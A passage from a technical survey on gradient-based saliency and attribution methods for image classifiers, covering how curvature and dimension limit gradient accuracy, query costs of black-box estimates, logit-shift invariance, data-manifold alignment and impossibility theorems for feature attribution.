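The first-order effect is the change in output the gradient predicts, and the estimate on the right assumes that the signs of the input changes are unrelated to the gradient. Only the error bound contains d. With K = 0.01, s = 0.01 and a gradient of length 1, the predicted effect is about 0.01 at either image size. The bound is 0.0015 at d = 3,072, or 15% of the predicted effect, and 0.098 at d = 196,608, or about ten times it.

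The error reaches this worst-case bound only if the gradient changes at the maximum rate K along the whole move. For example, the error can reach it when every pixel is brightened by the same amount, if the logit depends nonlinearly on the image's overall brightness and the gradient changes fastest in that direction.

Random changes usually produce errors far below the bound because they spread over all directions. If only 100 directions have curvature K and the rest have none, the average error is 50Ks², which does not grow with d. If half of all directions curve upwards and half downwards, the errors mostly cancel. For normally distributed changes with standard deviation s, the typical error is then about Ks²√(d/2), or 3% of the predicted effect for the large image. But if the logit curves upwards at rate K in every direction, changing every input by s, whether up or down, reaches the bound.

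The gradient also predicts more accurately when the changes line up with it. If all the gradient's entries are the same size, the predicted effect grows to s√d, or 4.4 for the large image, and the bound is about 2% of that. So the gradient can predict the effect of a deliberate attack fairly accurately while failing to predict the effect of an equally large change in brightness.

The calculation keeps K fixed as d grows, but K may change. If a network averages 64 copies of each pixel, K is 64 times smaller than for the same network applied to the original image, which exactly cancels the increase in d. High resolution alone therefore does not make a gradient unreliable. The problem arises when a network can respond sharply to fine differences between pixels.

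### The same explanation at different costs

Even where a gradient explanation is useful, someone who can only query the model may need many queries to estimate it. LIME, a common method for this situation, samples inputs near x, queries the model on each, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the outputs. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) studies a version for continuous inputs called C-LIME. C-LIME samples with Gaussian noise, as SmoothGrad does, and fits an ordinary linear regression that weights all samples equally.

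They proved that C-LIME and SmoothGrad converge to the same explanation as the number of samples grows. If a is a noisy copy of x with noise of standard deviation σ, both give input i the score

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}\big(f(a),\,a_i\big)}{\sigma^2}$$

The covariance measures how strongly the output and input i vary together. Dividing it by the variance of the noise gives the slope of the best-fitting line, which is the explanation C-LIME produces. Stein's lemma shows that this slope equals the average gradient when the noise is Gaussian.

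For example, the derivative of f(x) = x³ is zero at x = 0. With σ = 1, the average derivative over the noisy copies is 3 times the average of a², where a is the noise, which gives 3. The regression slope is the average of a × a³, which is also 3. Both methods therefore describe the function over the range of the noise rather than give its derivative at x = 0.

Agarwal and colleagues show that, for a fixed accuracy and a fixed chance of failure, a number of samples proportional to ln d is enough for SmoothGrad, while their bound for C-LIME is proportional to d ln d. Going from 3,072 to 196,608 inputs multiplies ln d by about 1.5 and d ln d by about 97. Each SmoothGrad sample uses a backward pass, which returns all d derivatives at once, whereas each C-LIME sample uses a query that returns a single number.

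SmoothGrad may not need the ln d. If no gradient is longer than M, the average of n independent gradients has a mean squared error of at most M²/n, whatever d is. With 100 noisy copies of an image, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most M/10.

Both results give a sufficient number of samples, so they do not prove that C-LIME fails with fewer. In the experiments, the two methods agreed closely with about 100 samples, far fewer than the theoretical bounds. But those experiments used small networks with 2, 11 and 15 inputs, so they cannot show what happens with images. C-LIME needs at least d + 1 samples, or 3,073 for a CIFAR-10 image, because a linear regression with an intercept has no unique solution with fewer.

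### Estimating a gradient from queries alone

The most direct method is to change one input at a time by a small step h and divide the change in the output by h. *Zeroth-Order Regularized Optimization (ZORO)* (2020) notes that this gives an accurate estimate but takes d + 1 queries. A cheaper-looking method changes all the inputs at once in a random direction v:

$$\hat g=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\frac{f(x+hv_k)-f(x)}{h}\,v_k$$

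Each fraction measures the slope in one direction, and multiplying by vₖ assigns that slope to the inputs that changed. If the directions are uniformly random with length √d, the average of many estimates approaches the gradient, apart from a small error due to the step size.

However, each estimate is very noisy because the formula scores every input from a single slope, which contains no information about the other d − 1 directions. *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) calculates that the variance of one estimate is (d − 1)‖∇f(x)‖², even if the slope is exact. Averaging n independent estimates divides this variance by n.

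For a saliency map, the noise in each entry matters most. With n random directions, this noise is about ‖∇f(x)‖/√n, while a typical entry of the gradient has size ‖∇f(x)‖/√d, so a typical pixel stands out from the noise only when n is larger than d. Reducing the total error to 10% of the gradient's length takes about 307,000 random directions at d = 3,072 and nearly 20 million at d = 196,608.

Choosing directions at right angles to one another avoids much of this waste. Feng and Wang (2022), in *Stochastic Zeroth Order Gradient and Hessian Estimators*, show that with k such directions the variance is proportional to d/k − 1, so it nearly disappears when k = d, which again takes about as many queries as there are inputs. The limit is stricter if the model's outputs are noisy. In that case, according to *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Zero-Order Stochastic Gradient Estimation* (2020),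 no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(d/T) after T queries.

In *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) used random queries to produce saliency maps for closed models, including GPT-Vision. Their estimator multiplies the model's output at each noisy copy of the input by the added noise, then divides by the noise variance, σ². On average it gives the same result as SmoothGrad, but Zhang, Feng and colleagues describe the estimator's variance as "unbearable" for complex models with many inputs.

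Their basic formula also multiplies the noise z by the whole logit f(x + z) instead of the difference f(x + z) − f(x). With a logit of 10, a gradient of length 1 and σ = 0.1, this makes the variance roughly 10,000 times as large. Subtracting f(x) takes one extra query and does not change the average.

Zhang and colleagues reduce the variance by adding noise to one random rectangle of the image at a time. Their proof compares the methods at an equal number of noisy copies per pixel. If each rectangle covers a tenth of the image, the rectangle method needs ten times as many queries to reach that number as adding noise to the whole image does.

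Estimating fewer numbers also reduces the computation needed. *Towards Fast LLM Fine-tuning through Zeroth-Order Optimization with Projected Gradient-Aligned Perturbations* (2025) shows that when the random changes are limited to q directions, the variance of the estimate is about q + 1 times the squared length of the gradient within those directions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values but only 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Changing whole squares makes the estimate practical to compute, but it gives one score per square and no information about detail within the square.

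Measuring the gradient also takes fewer queries if only a few of its entries are large, because an algorithm can search for those few. But in the theory of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the entries are all of similar size, at least before training. A user would therefore have to check whether a given model's gradient has only a few large entries. Someone who only wants to know the effect of one particular change can measure it with two queries and doesn't need the gradient.

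### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A network might avoid large gradients by being smoother, but dimension affects the cost of that too. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant L of a model that fits its training data very closely. For n training examples and p parameters, it is roughly

$$L\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

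The formula leaves out logarithms and a factor that depends on how closely the model fits the data. About n parameters are usually enough to fit n examples, but keeping L constant takes about nd parameters.

The argument starts with one fixed function and labels of +1 or −1 assigned by coin flips. In many high-dimensional distributions, the values of a function with Lipschitz constant L cluster within about L/√d of their average. To fit the labels, the function has to be near +1 on about half of the examples and near −1 on the rest, so many of its values must be far from the average. The probability that it fits all n labels is about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, again leaving out logarithms. For one of them to fit the data, p has to be at least about nd/L², and solving for L gives the law.

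The clustering property, called isoperimetry, is the most important assumption. It holds for Gaussian data and for points spread evenly over a sphere, if the inputs are scaled so that their typical length does not grow with d. The law also covers mixtures of such distributions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption, and Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, explains that the limit then becomes √(n/p), with no d. So dimension matters here only if the data spread out in many directions.

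The law also assumes that the labels contain random noise and that the model fits them closely enough to fit part of that noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training early could avoid the law's conclusion. The law further assumes that the weights are not extremely large, and Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unlimited weights that violate it. For two-layer networks with piecewise-linear units such as ReLU, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves the law without any limit on the weights, up to one logarithmic factor.

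For real images, the number of pixels is probably the wrong value for d, because neighbouring pixels are similar. Copying pixels, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did, adds no new directions of variation, so the law gives no reason to use a larger network for the enlarged images. Bubeck and Sellke tried an effective dimension of 15 to 150 for MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and got a requirement of about 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments by other researchers, accuracy under attack jumped at about 200,000 parameters and was still rising at 3 million.

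For ImageNet, the same reasoning gave an estimate of 10 to 100 billion parameters, while networks trained to resist attacks had 0.1 to 1 billion at the time. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative, and it matches the MNIST results only to within a factor of about ten. More parameters may not be enough. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which one type of model remained sensitive to small changes in its input however many parameters it had.

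The law sets a lower bound on L, but how far a gradient stays accurate depends on K. For probabilities, though not for logits, K must be at least L², the square of the largest gradient norm. So if the law requires L to be at least about √(nd/p), K must be at least about nd/p.

Both limits concern the steepest point in the input space, which may be far from the image a user wants to explain. Bubeck and Sellke note that a model can fit the data even when its average squared gradient is exponentially small.

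## Theory: gradients in directions that the data never test

Training changes a classifier's weights to improve its probabilities on the training examples, and the usual loss has no term for the gradient with respect to the input. Two networks can therefore give identical probabilities for every real image and still produce different saliency maps. The maps can differ partly because of how softmax turns logits into probabilities, and partly because real images occupy so little of the input space.

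### A function shared by every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that a classifier's logit gradients can change arbitrarily while its probabilities stay the same. With two classes, cat and dog, softmax gives

$$p_{\text{cat}}=\frac{e^{f_{\text{cat}}}}{e^{f_{\text{cat}}}+e^{f_{\text{dog}}}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(f_{\text{cat}}-f_{\text{dog}})}}$$

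The probability of "cat" depends only on the difference between the two logits. Adding the same function g(x) to both leaves this probability unchanged at every input, but adds ∇g(x) to the gradient of each logit. The same is true for any number of classes.

Suppose x₁ is a pixel on the animal, x₂ is a pixel in the corner of the photograph, and the logits for cat and dog are x₁ and −x₁. The gradient of the cat logit is (1, 0), so the map highlights the animal. Now add g(x) = 5x₂ to both logits. The gradient of the cat logit becomes (1, 5), and the corner pixel looks five times as important as the animal, although it has no effect on either probability. The map is misleading because the logit contains a term that is irrelevant to the decision. Smoothness does not prevent this, since both networks are linear and K is zero.

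In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), Lerma and Lucas tried this on VGG19, a standard image classifier. They used Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from the gradient with respect to a late layer's activations rather than the pixels. They added to every logit 10 times the sum of the activations in the top left position of the last pooling layer. The heatmaps for a football, a maze and a dog all moved to the top left corner, while every probability stayed the same. Further training would not undo the change, because the loss does not depend on the shift.

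They built this shift by hand, and ordinary training probably leaves a smaller one. For each training example, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits sum to zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the average of the last layer's weights across classes at its random starting value. With 1,000 classes, that average is typically about 32 times smaller than the starting weight for a single class. But this average multiplies features that change during training, so its effect on a saliency map could still grow.

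### Cancelling the shift

Explaining a log-probability instead of a logit removes the shift. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out how gradients pass through softmax. For class c, the result is

$$\nabla \log p_c=\nabla f_c-\sum_i p_i\,\nabla f_i$$

Adding g to every logit adds ∇g to the first term. It also adds ∇g to the sum that the formula subtracts, because the probabilities sum to 1, so the two cancel. In the example, at x₁ = 1, the probability of "cat" is 0.88 and the gradient of its logarithm is (0.24, 0) for both networks, so the corner pixel correctly scores zero.

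However, this gradient shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. At x₁ = 5, the probability is 0.99995 and the gradient is (0.00009, 0). The gradient of the probability shrinks too, because it is p_c times the gradient of the log-probability. For a single image, the maps from the two gradients differ only in scale, which explains why Lerma and Lucas saw barely any difference between them when they used Grad-CAM.

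Taking the gradient of the difference f_cat − f_dog also cancels the shift and gives (2, 0) at every input. But with 1,000 classes, the user has to choose which class to compare with, and the pixels that distinguish a cat from a dog may not be those that distinguish a cat from an aeroplane. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) shows that applying Grad-CAM to a class's probability compares that class with all the others at once and weights each comparison by the other class's probability.

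Experiments don't settle whether to explain logits or probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tests attributions on networks with a planted trigger pattern. Gradient-based methods located the trigger better when they explained logits, despite the theoretical objection, but their results varied considerably between the two.

### Ripples that survive the correction

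The loss cancels the shift, but its gradients can still be misleading if it contains a small, rapid oscillation like the one in x + 0.01 sin(1000x). Srinivas and Fleuret show that dimension makes this worse. Adding ε sin(m(x₁ + … + x_d)) changes the loss by at most ε, but it can change each derivative by εm and the sum of their absolute values by εmd. With ε = 0.001 and m = 1,000, each derivative can change by 1, and the sum can change by 3,072 for a small colour image. They conclude that the gradients of high-dimensional models are not well behaved in general, and that their behaviour depends on both smoothness and dimension.

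A curvature bound separates the two effects. If two losses differ by at most ε everywhere, and the curvature of their difference is at most K, then their gradients differ by a vector of length at most √(2εK), whatever the dimension. If the vector were longer, a short move along it would push the losses more than ε apart. For ε = 0.001 and K = 10, the limit is 0.14. The sum of the absolute differences between the gradients' components can still be √d times as large, or about 7.8 for d = 3,072. The ripple above exceeds this limit only because its curvature is about 3 million.

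### Logits as a description of the data

If logit gradients can be almost anything, it is puzzling that the maps of ordinary networks often show recognisable objects. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier contains an implicit density model, a hidden estimate of how common each image is within each class. If all classes are equally common, one can read the logits this way:

$$p(x\mid y=i)\;\propto\; e^{f_i(x)}$$

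Applying Bayes' rule to these densities recovers the softmax probabilities. The gradient of a logit is then the direction in which an image becomes more typical of that logit's class. Adding g to every logit multiplies all the densities by e^g. This changes how common each image is without changing which class is likelier. On this account, gradients look meaningful when the implicit densities resemble those of real images.

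To test this, they trained versions of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network with skip connections, on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100. One version used score matching, which pulls the gradients of the model's implicit log-density towards those of the data's log-density, and another used a penalty that did the reverse. They then generated images by starting from random inputs and repeatedly changing them to raise the logit of a chosen class, and measured how often an independent classifier recognised that class.

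| Training | Accuracy on real images | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Reversed score matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Penalty on gradient size | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The networks trained with score matching or a gradient penalty also did best in a faithfulness test, which measured how much accuracy remained after the pixels with the smallest gradients were replaced by the image's average colour. But even when the test was run on the ordinary network, their gradients ranked the pixels better than that network's own gradient did. No other gradient can describe a network's derivatives better than its own, so theirs must contain useful information about which pixels in an image are dispensable.

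The density account does not easily explain some of these results. The gradient penalty does not involve densities, yet it gave the most recognisable images. The ordinary network also assigned higher densities to noisy images than to real ones, so it is not obvious that a good density model explains its gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training would produce a good density model, and they advise against using logit gradients for interpretation.

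### The directions that training leaves alone

Using log-probabilities does not remove the other source of freedom, which is input directions that the training data never test. An example is the model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained on data in which x₂ is always zero. The derivative of the output with respect to w₂ is x₂, so training leaves w₂ at its random starting value. The gradient with respect to the input is (w₁, w₂), so training has no effect on its second entry. That entry is still a correct derivative, because changing x₂ would change the output at that rate.

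Real images come close to this situation. They lie near a data manifold, the small part of the input space that real data occupy. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) report in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that 98 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 directions account for 90% of its variance and 216 account for 95%. For MNIST, the numbers are 86 and 153 of 784.

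They analysed a ReLU network with one hidden layer, whose incoming weights start with a variance of 1/d and are the only weights that training changes. The training data lie in a flat subspace with k dimensions. Each training step changes a unit's weights by a combination of training inputs, which all lie in the subspace, so the part of the weights at right angles to it never changes. If a share a of the units is on for some input in the subspace, the part of the gradient at right angles to the data almost certainly has a length of at least

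$$\sqrt{\frac{a\,(d-k)}{2d}}$$

With half the units on and data that fill 98 of 3,072 dimensions, this is 0.49, however long training lasts.

Melamed and colleagues also proved that moving along a single direction at right angles to the data can change the network's decision for any input in the subspace. The distance required grows with the size of the output, not the input, so it can be comparatively small. But the proof requires far more unused directions than hidden units. In the CIFAR-10 example, it covers networks with at most eight hidden units. The researchers call this a limitation of their technique, and it does not apply to the result on gradients.

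Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, gradually removes the leftover part. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.0005, the leftover part falls to 0.7% of its starting length after 100,000 steps. Smaller starting weights also help. In an experiment on MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions, reducing the first layer's starting weights in a three-layer network made the network harder to fool with changes across the data, but barely affected how easily changes along the data could fool it.

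The theorems assume that the data lie exactly in a flat subspace, and Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem. Real images also vary slightly in nearly every direction, so training has some influence in all those directions. Still, large networks seem to have a related problem. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses the term "perceptual manifold" for the set of inputs that a network classifies as examples of a concept, and attributes adversarial examples to this manifold having too many dimensions. More robust networks had perceptual manifolds of lower dimension. For CLIP, a model that matches images to text, inputs sampled from the manifold for "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise.

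### Measuring how much of a gradient lies along the data

If the part of a gradient that points across the manifold is largely left over from initialisation, the part that points along it might make a better explanation. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) proposed in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* that attributions are more structured and explanatory the closer they lie to the tangent space, the set of directions in which an image can change slightly and remain on the manifold.

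Nobody knows the exact manifold of real photographs, so the researchers made a dataset with a known one. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, on handwritten digits, and used its second half to generate new 1,024-pixel digits from 10 numbers each. Differentiating this generator gave the 10 tangent directions at each image. They then trained a classifier on the generated digits, projected its attributions onto the tangent space, and divided the length of each projection by the length of the whole attribution. With k = 10 tangent directions and d = 1,024 pixels, this ratio is about √(k/d), or 0.1, for a random attribution.

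The classifier's gradient scored 0.31 on average and gradient times input scored 0.40. After adversarial training, the gradient scored 0.68. Squaring the gradient's two scores gives the share of its squared length that lay along the data, which was about 10% before adversarial training and 46% after. The ordinary classifier was roughly three times as sensitive to a typical direction along the manifold as to one across it, but there were 1,014 directions across it and only 10 along it. Enlarging the images to 256 by 256 pixels lowered every method's score.

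During training, alignment rose quickly from the random level, then declined as the classifier fitted the labels more closely, except with adversarial training.

Bordt and colleagues also asked people to compare maps without telling them that the maps were explanations. In 300 comparisons on CIFAR-10, participants judged that gradient times input highlighted the object better 217 times, and that the raw gradient did 36 times. The average fraction in the tangent space was 0.43 for gradient times input and 0.27 for the raw gradient. This comparison supports the hypothesis less than it seems to, because multiplying by the input copies shapes from the image into the map. In another test, participants compared two randomly chosen attributions for the same digit. They judged the one closer to the tangent space more structured 315 times and the other 143 times.

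These judgements are good evidence that alignment makes a map look structured, but not that it makes the map more accurate about the classifier. Bordt and colleagues point out that a random vector from the tangent space also looks structured, even though it is unrelated to the classifier. They therefore regard alignment as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation.

One of their own theorems casts doubt on whether alignment with the tangent space is necessary. They constructed a classifier with no test errors whose gradient lies in the tangent space for over 49% of inputs and at right angles to it for over 49%. The data lie on a closed curve that runs along the first coordinate about half the time, and the label depends only on the sign of that coordinate. The classifier's gradient always points along the first coordinate, so it identifies the one coordinate that determines the label,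 even where it is at right angles to the tangent space.

Projection can help against deliberate deception. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that widely used explanations are easy to manipulate, and proposes projecting them onto the tangent space to make this harder. However, estimating that space is difficult and takes a lot of computation for datasets like ImageNet. Projection also discards the directions orthogonal to that space, which an auditor looking for adversarial weaknesses would need to see.

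### Why robust models have recognisable gradients

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain recognisable gradients by off-manifold robustness, meaning that a model responds less to changes across the data than to changes along them. For very small random noise, the average squared change in the output is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. If the noise is only across the manifold, just that part of the gradient counts. Dividing one by the other gives

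$$\frac{\text{average squared response to noise across the data}}{\text{average squared response to all noise}}=\frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{across}}\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

A model is therefore robust across the manifold exactly when its gradient lies mostly along it.

They also considered a Bayes-optimal classifier, which knows the true probability of each class for every image. If the background of a photograph is independent of the class, changing it cannot change those probabilities, so the gradient is zero for background pixels and highlights only the object. But in datasets with many different classes, backgrounds often carry information about the class, and then even this classifier's gradient can cover the whole image.

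Adversarial training and penalties on the gradient's size treat all directions alike. But they tend to remove a model's sensitivity across the manifold first, because this does not worsen its fit to the training data, whereas reducing sensitivity along the manifold makes the classes harder to tell apart.

Srinivas and colleagues observed this in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different kinds and strengths of robust training. With little or no robust training, the networks responded more to noise across the manifold than along it. Stronger robust training reduced the response across the manifold while the response along it stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain strength, the response along the manifold also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply.

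The gradients were most recognisable at intermediate strengths. The researchers measured this by comparing them with the gradient of the log-density of images, which they estimated with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. This reference contains no information about the classifier, so a high score shows that a gradient resembles real image structure but doesn't show that it is faithful to the classifier. The researchers acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that robust training produces off-manifold robustness.

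*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) suggests that aligned gradients may explain why attackers can reconstruct more private information from robust models.

Robust training does not remove the logit shift either, because adding g to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged on adversarially altered images. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites Srinivas and Fleuret's work as a reason to guide an image generator with a robust classifier, whose gradients it describes as resistant to arbitrary manipulation. That can be true only of gradients of the loss or the probabilities.

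### Does a map that looks like the object explain more?

The best evidence that the gradients of robust networks concentrate on relevant pixels comes from experiments in which researchers know where those pixels are. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, made images with a handwritten digit in one half and an uninformative pattern in the other, and varied which half held the digit. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both halves, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. Srinivas and colleagues added a letter "A" to images of digits as a distraction. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

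In both experiments, the robust networks were less sensitive to the irrelevant pixels, so their cleaner maps were accurate. The ordinary networks' maps may also have been accurate. Shah and colleagues attribute the highlighting of the uninformative half to other training images that had their digit there, and a network that has learned to detect digits in both halves may well respond to changes in both.

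A map can also look like the object for reasons unrelated to the network, for example because it is a random tangent vector or has been multiplied by the input. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) describes an explanation that highlights a cat when the model relied on the litter box. For a classifier that relies on a watermark, a map that shows only the object is worse than one that shows the watermark. A raw gradient that looks like the object is therefore some evidence that the network ignores changes elsewhere, but only a test on the network can confirm this. A clear map from an adversarially trained network is no evidence about the ordinary network it replaced, because the two have different gradients.

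## Whether attributions predict the effect of changing an input

One way to test an attribution is to change an input and see how the network's output changes. For example, someone might infer from a feature's large positive score that raising the feature would raise the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large family of methods, such inferences are not guaranteed to be more reliable than random guessing.

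### Reading an attribution as a hypothesis test

Suppose a user wants to know whether raising feature j by a certain amount would raise a model's output. The answer is yes for some models and no for others. The user sees the attribution at x but not the model's other outputs, and applies a rule such as "answer yes if feature j's score is above 0.1".

The rule's sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all "yes" models, that it outputs yes, and its specificity is the lowest probability, over all "no" models, that it outputs no. A perfect rule has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1. A rule that doesn't use the attribution and outputs yes with probability q has a sensitivity of q and a specificity of 1 − q, which add up to 1. An attribution therefore offers a guarantee only if the sensitivity and specificity of some rule based on it add up to more than 1.

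The same framing covers other end-tasks, such as whether a model relies on a spurious feature like a watermark.

The main theorem concerns attributions that are both complete and linear. An attribution is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. It is linear if the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. SHAP reveals the features to the model in every possible order, fills in the unrevealed ones from reference data, and scores each feature by the average change in output when it is revealed. Its baseline output is the model's average output over the reference data.

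### Opposite models with the same scores

With a single feature, completeness determines the score. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, the score must be f(1) − f(0). Now compare two models:

$$f(x)=x,\qquad g(x)=3x-2x^2$$

The functions f and g both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so the feature gets a score of 1 for each. But at the input, f is rising at a rate of 1 and g is falling at a rate of 1. Raising x to 1.2 changes f to 1.2 and g to 0.72.

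With many features, linearity extends the same construction to any network. Let h = 2xⱼ(1 − xⱼ), which depends only on feature j and is zero at both the baseline and the input. For h, Integrated Gradients gives every other feature a score of zero because h does not depend on them. By completeness, feature j must also score zero. Adding h to a network therefore leaves its output and all d scores at x unchanged, but lowers its slope there in feature j by 2. Adding a large enough multiple of h reverses any positive slope. For SHAP, h must also average zero over the reference data, which a slightly more flexible function can do.

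Any rule that reads only the scores must treat the two networks alike. If it answers yes with probability q for one, it does so for the other, and one of these answers should be no. So

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le q+(1-q)=1$$

Changing the threshold or combining all d scores in a cleverer way doesn't help. The result requires the class of possible models to contain such pairs, a condition that Bilodeau and colleagues call "moderately rich" and say neural networks easily satisfy.

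### The reliable radius of the plain gradient

The plain gradient is linear but not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. The gradient distinguishes f from g because their derivatives at the input are 1 and −1. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* includes a proposition that the gradient succeeds when the change to the input is small enough.

As printed, this claim is too strong. The proof, in the January 2024 revision that matches the journal version, chooses a radius that is small enough for one model and then uses it for the whole class. But for any radius r, the class can contain a network whose output depends on the increase t in the feature as follows:

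$$2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-r/2)$$

A network's output can be flat at x and for the first half of a move of length r, then rise at a rate of 2. The output rises by r over the whole move, but the gradient at x is zero, the same as for a network whose output never changes. A smaller radius would resolve the problem for this pair, but not for a pair in which one network starts to rise within that smaller radius. Each network may have a radius within which its gradient predicts the change, but no single radius works for a class that contains such networks for every r.

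A bound on curvature repairs the claim. Suppose every model in the class has curvature at most K, and the user wants to distinguish two cases. In the first, raising the feature by r raises the output at an average rate of at least ε. In the second, the average rate is at most ε/2. Dividing the Taylor error bound by r shows that the average rate differs from the derivative at x by at most Kr/2. This is less than ε/4 if

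$$r<\frac{\varepsilon}{2K}$$

The derivative is then above 3ε/4 in the first case and below it in the second, so a threshold of 3ε/4 gives the right answer for every model in the class, with sensitivity and specificity of 1.

The radius cannot be any larger for this pair of hypotheses. At r = ε/(2K), a parabola that curves upwards at rate K and one that curves downwards at the same rate can both have a derivative of 3ε/4, but the first has an average rate of ε and the second has an average rate of ε/2.

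For the rippled function x + 0.01 sin(1000x), K is 10,000, so with ε = 1 the reliable radius is 0.00005. For a ReLU network, the guarantee covers only input changes that stay within one linear region.

The same argument applies to changing many features at once if r is the length of the whole change and ε is the rate per unit of length. If all 3,072 values of a small colour image change equally, each can change by only about 1/55 of the reliable radius. For an image with 196,608 values, the fraction is about 1/443.

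### When curvature also protects the complete methods

Curvature also limits how badly Integrated Gradients can mislead. At a fraction α of the way along the path from the baseline x′ to the input x, the remaining distance is (1 − α)‖x − x′‖, so the gradient there differs from the gradient at x by at most K times that distance. Averaging over the path gives

$$\big\|\text{average gradient on the path}-\nabla f(x)\big\|\le\frac K2\,\|x-x'\|$$

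The pair f and g reaches this limit. The average slope of g along the path is 1 and its slope at the input is −1, a difference of 2. The curvature of g is 4 and the path has length 1, so the limit is also 2. A class of models with much less curvature could not contain this g.

For images, however, the path from the baseline is long. If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and the baseline is black, the distance to a white image is √d, so the limit for 3,072 values is about 28K. This argument for Integrated Gradients requires low curvature all the way to the baseline, whereas the plain gradient requires it only over the change the user is considering.

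Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove a related result for a whole family of methods. They consider attributions that are complete and linear and that always give an ignored feature a score of zero. For a smooth model, the scores equal the gradient times the difference between the input and the baseline, plus a remainder. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, the length of the remainder is at most

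$$\frac{L_x\,d\,K}{2}$$

Here Lₓ limits how much the scores at x can change when the model's outputs change by at most 1 everywhere. The bound grows with both curvature and dimension. For d = 3,072 it is 1,536 LₓK, which is useful only for models that are very nearly linear.

The result applies to SHAP, because each SHAP score is an average of differences between outputs, so it cannot change by more than 2. But Integrated Gradients has no finite Lₓ when there is more than one feature. The function 0.01 sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)) always stays between −0.01 and 0.01. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where x₁ equals x₂, its derivative with respect to x₁ is always 10, so the scores are 10 and −10. They add up to zero, as completeness requires, but each is a thousand times the size of the function's largest output.

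Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend their argument to ReLU networks by smoothing the network slightly, then reducing the smoothing to zero. The attributions may converge, but K goes to infinity as the kinks sharpen, so the bound on the remainder becomes useless.

### Results on trained networks

A worst-case theorem does not show how attributions perform on the networks people train in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They used ten networks for each dataset and tested attributions at 20 examples.

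ROC curves summarise the results. Each curve evaluates a rule that predicts an effect whenever a feature's attribution score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the features that really have the effect, but also produces more false alarms. The curve plots the share of real effects caught against the share of features without the effect that are wrongly flagged, as the threshold varies. Random guessing gives a diagonal line, and a useful attribution gives a curve well above it.

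On the image datasets, all the methods performed close to chance. For practitioners, this is stronger evidence than the theorem, because nobody built these networks to make attributions fail. Completeness cannot fully explain the poor results, since the methods without it did no better on images.

An important limit of this result is that the features were single pixels. The test therefore measures how well an attribution ranks many tiny effects, whereas a user normally wants to know about a whole object or watermark.

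Scores that are almost useless for single pixels could still be informative about a region. Suppose that pixels that matter score 0.2 higher on average than pixels that don't, and that each score has random error with a standard deviation of 1. Comparing one pixel of each kind identifies the one that matters only 56% of the time. If the errors are independent, comparing the total scores of two 10 by 10 patches, one of each kind, identifies the right patch 92% of the time. If neighbouring pixels share the same errors, adding up their scores improves accuracy much less. The experiments do not show whether the errors are closer to independent or shared.

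### Querying the model directly

Once the end-task is defined, a user can also change the input and run the model on it. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that doing this repeatedly can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex.

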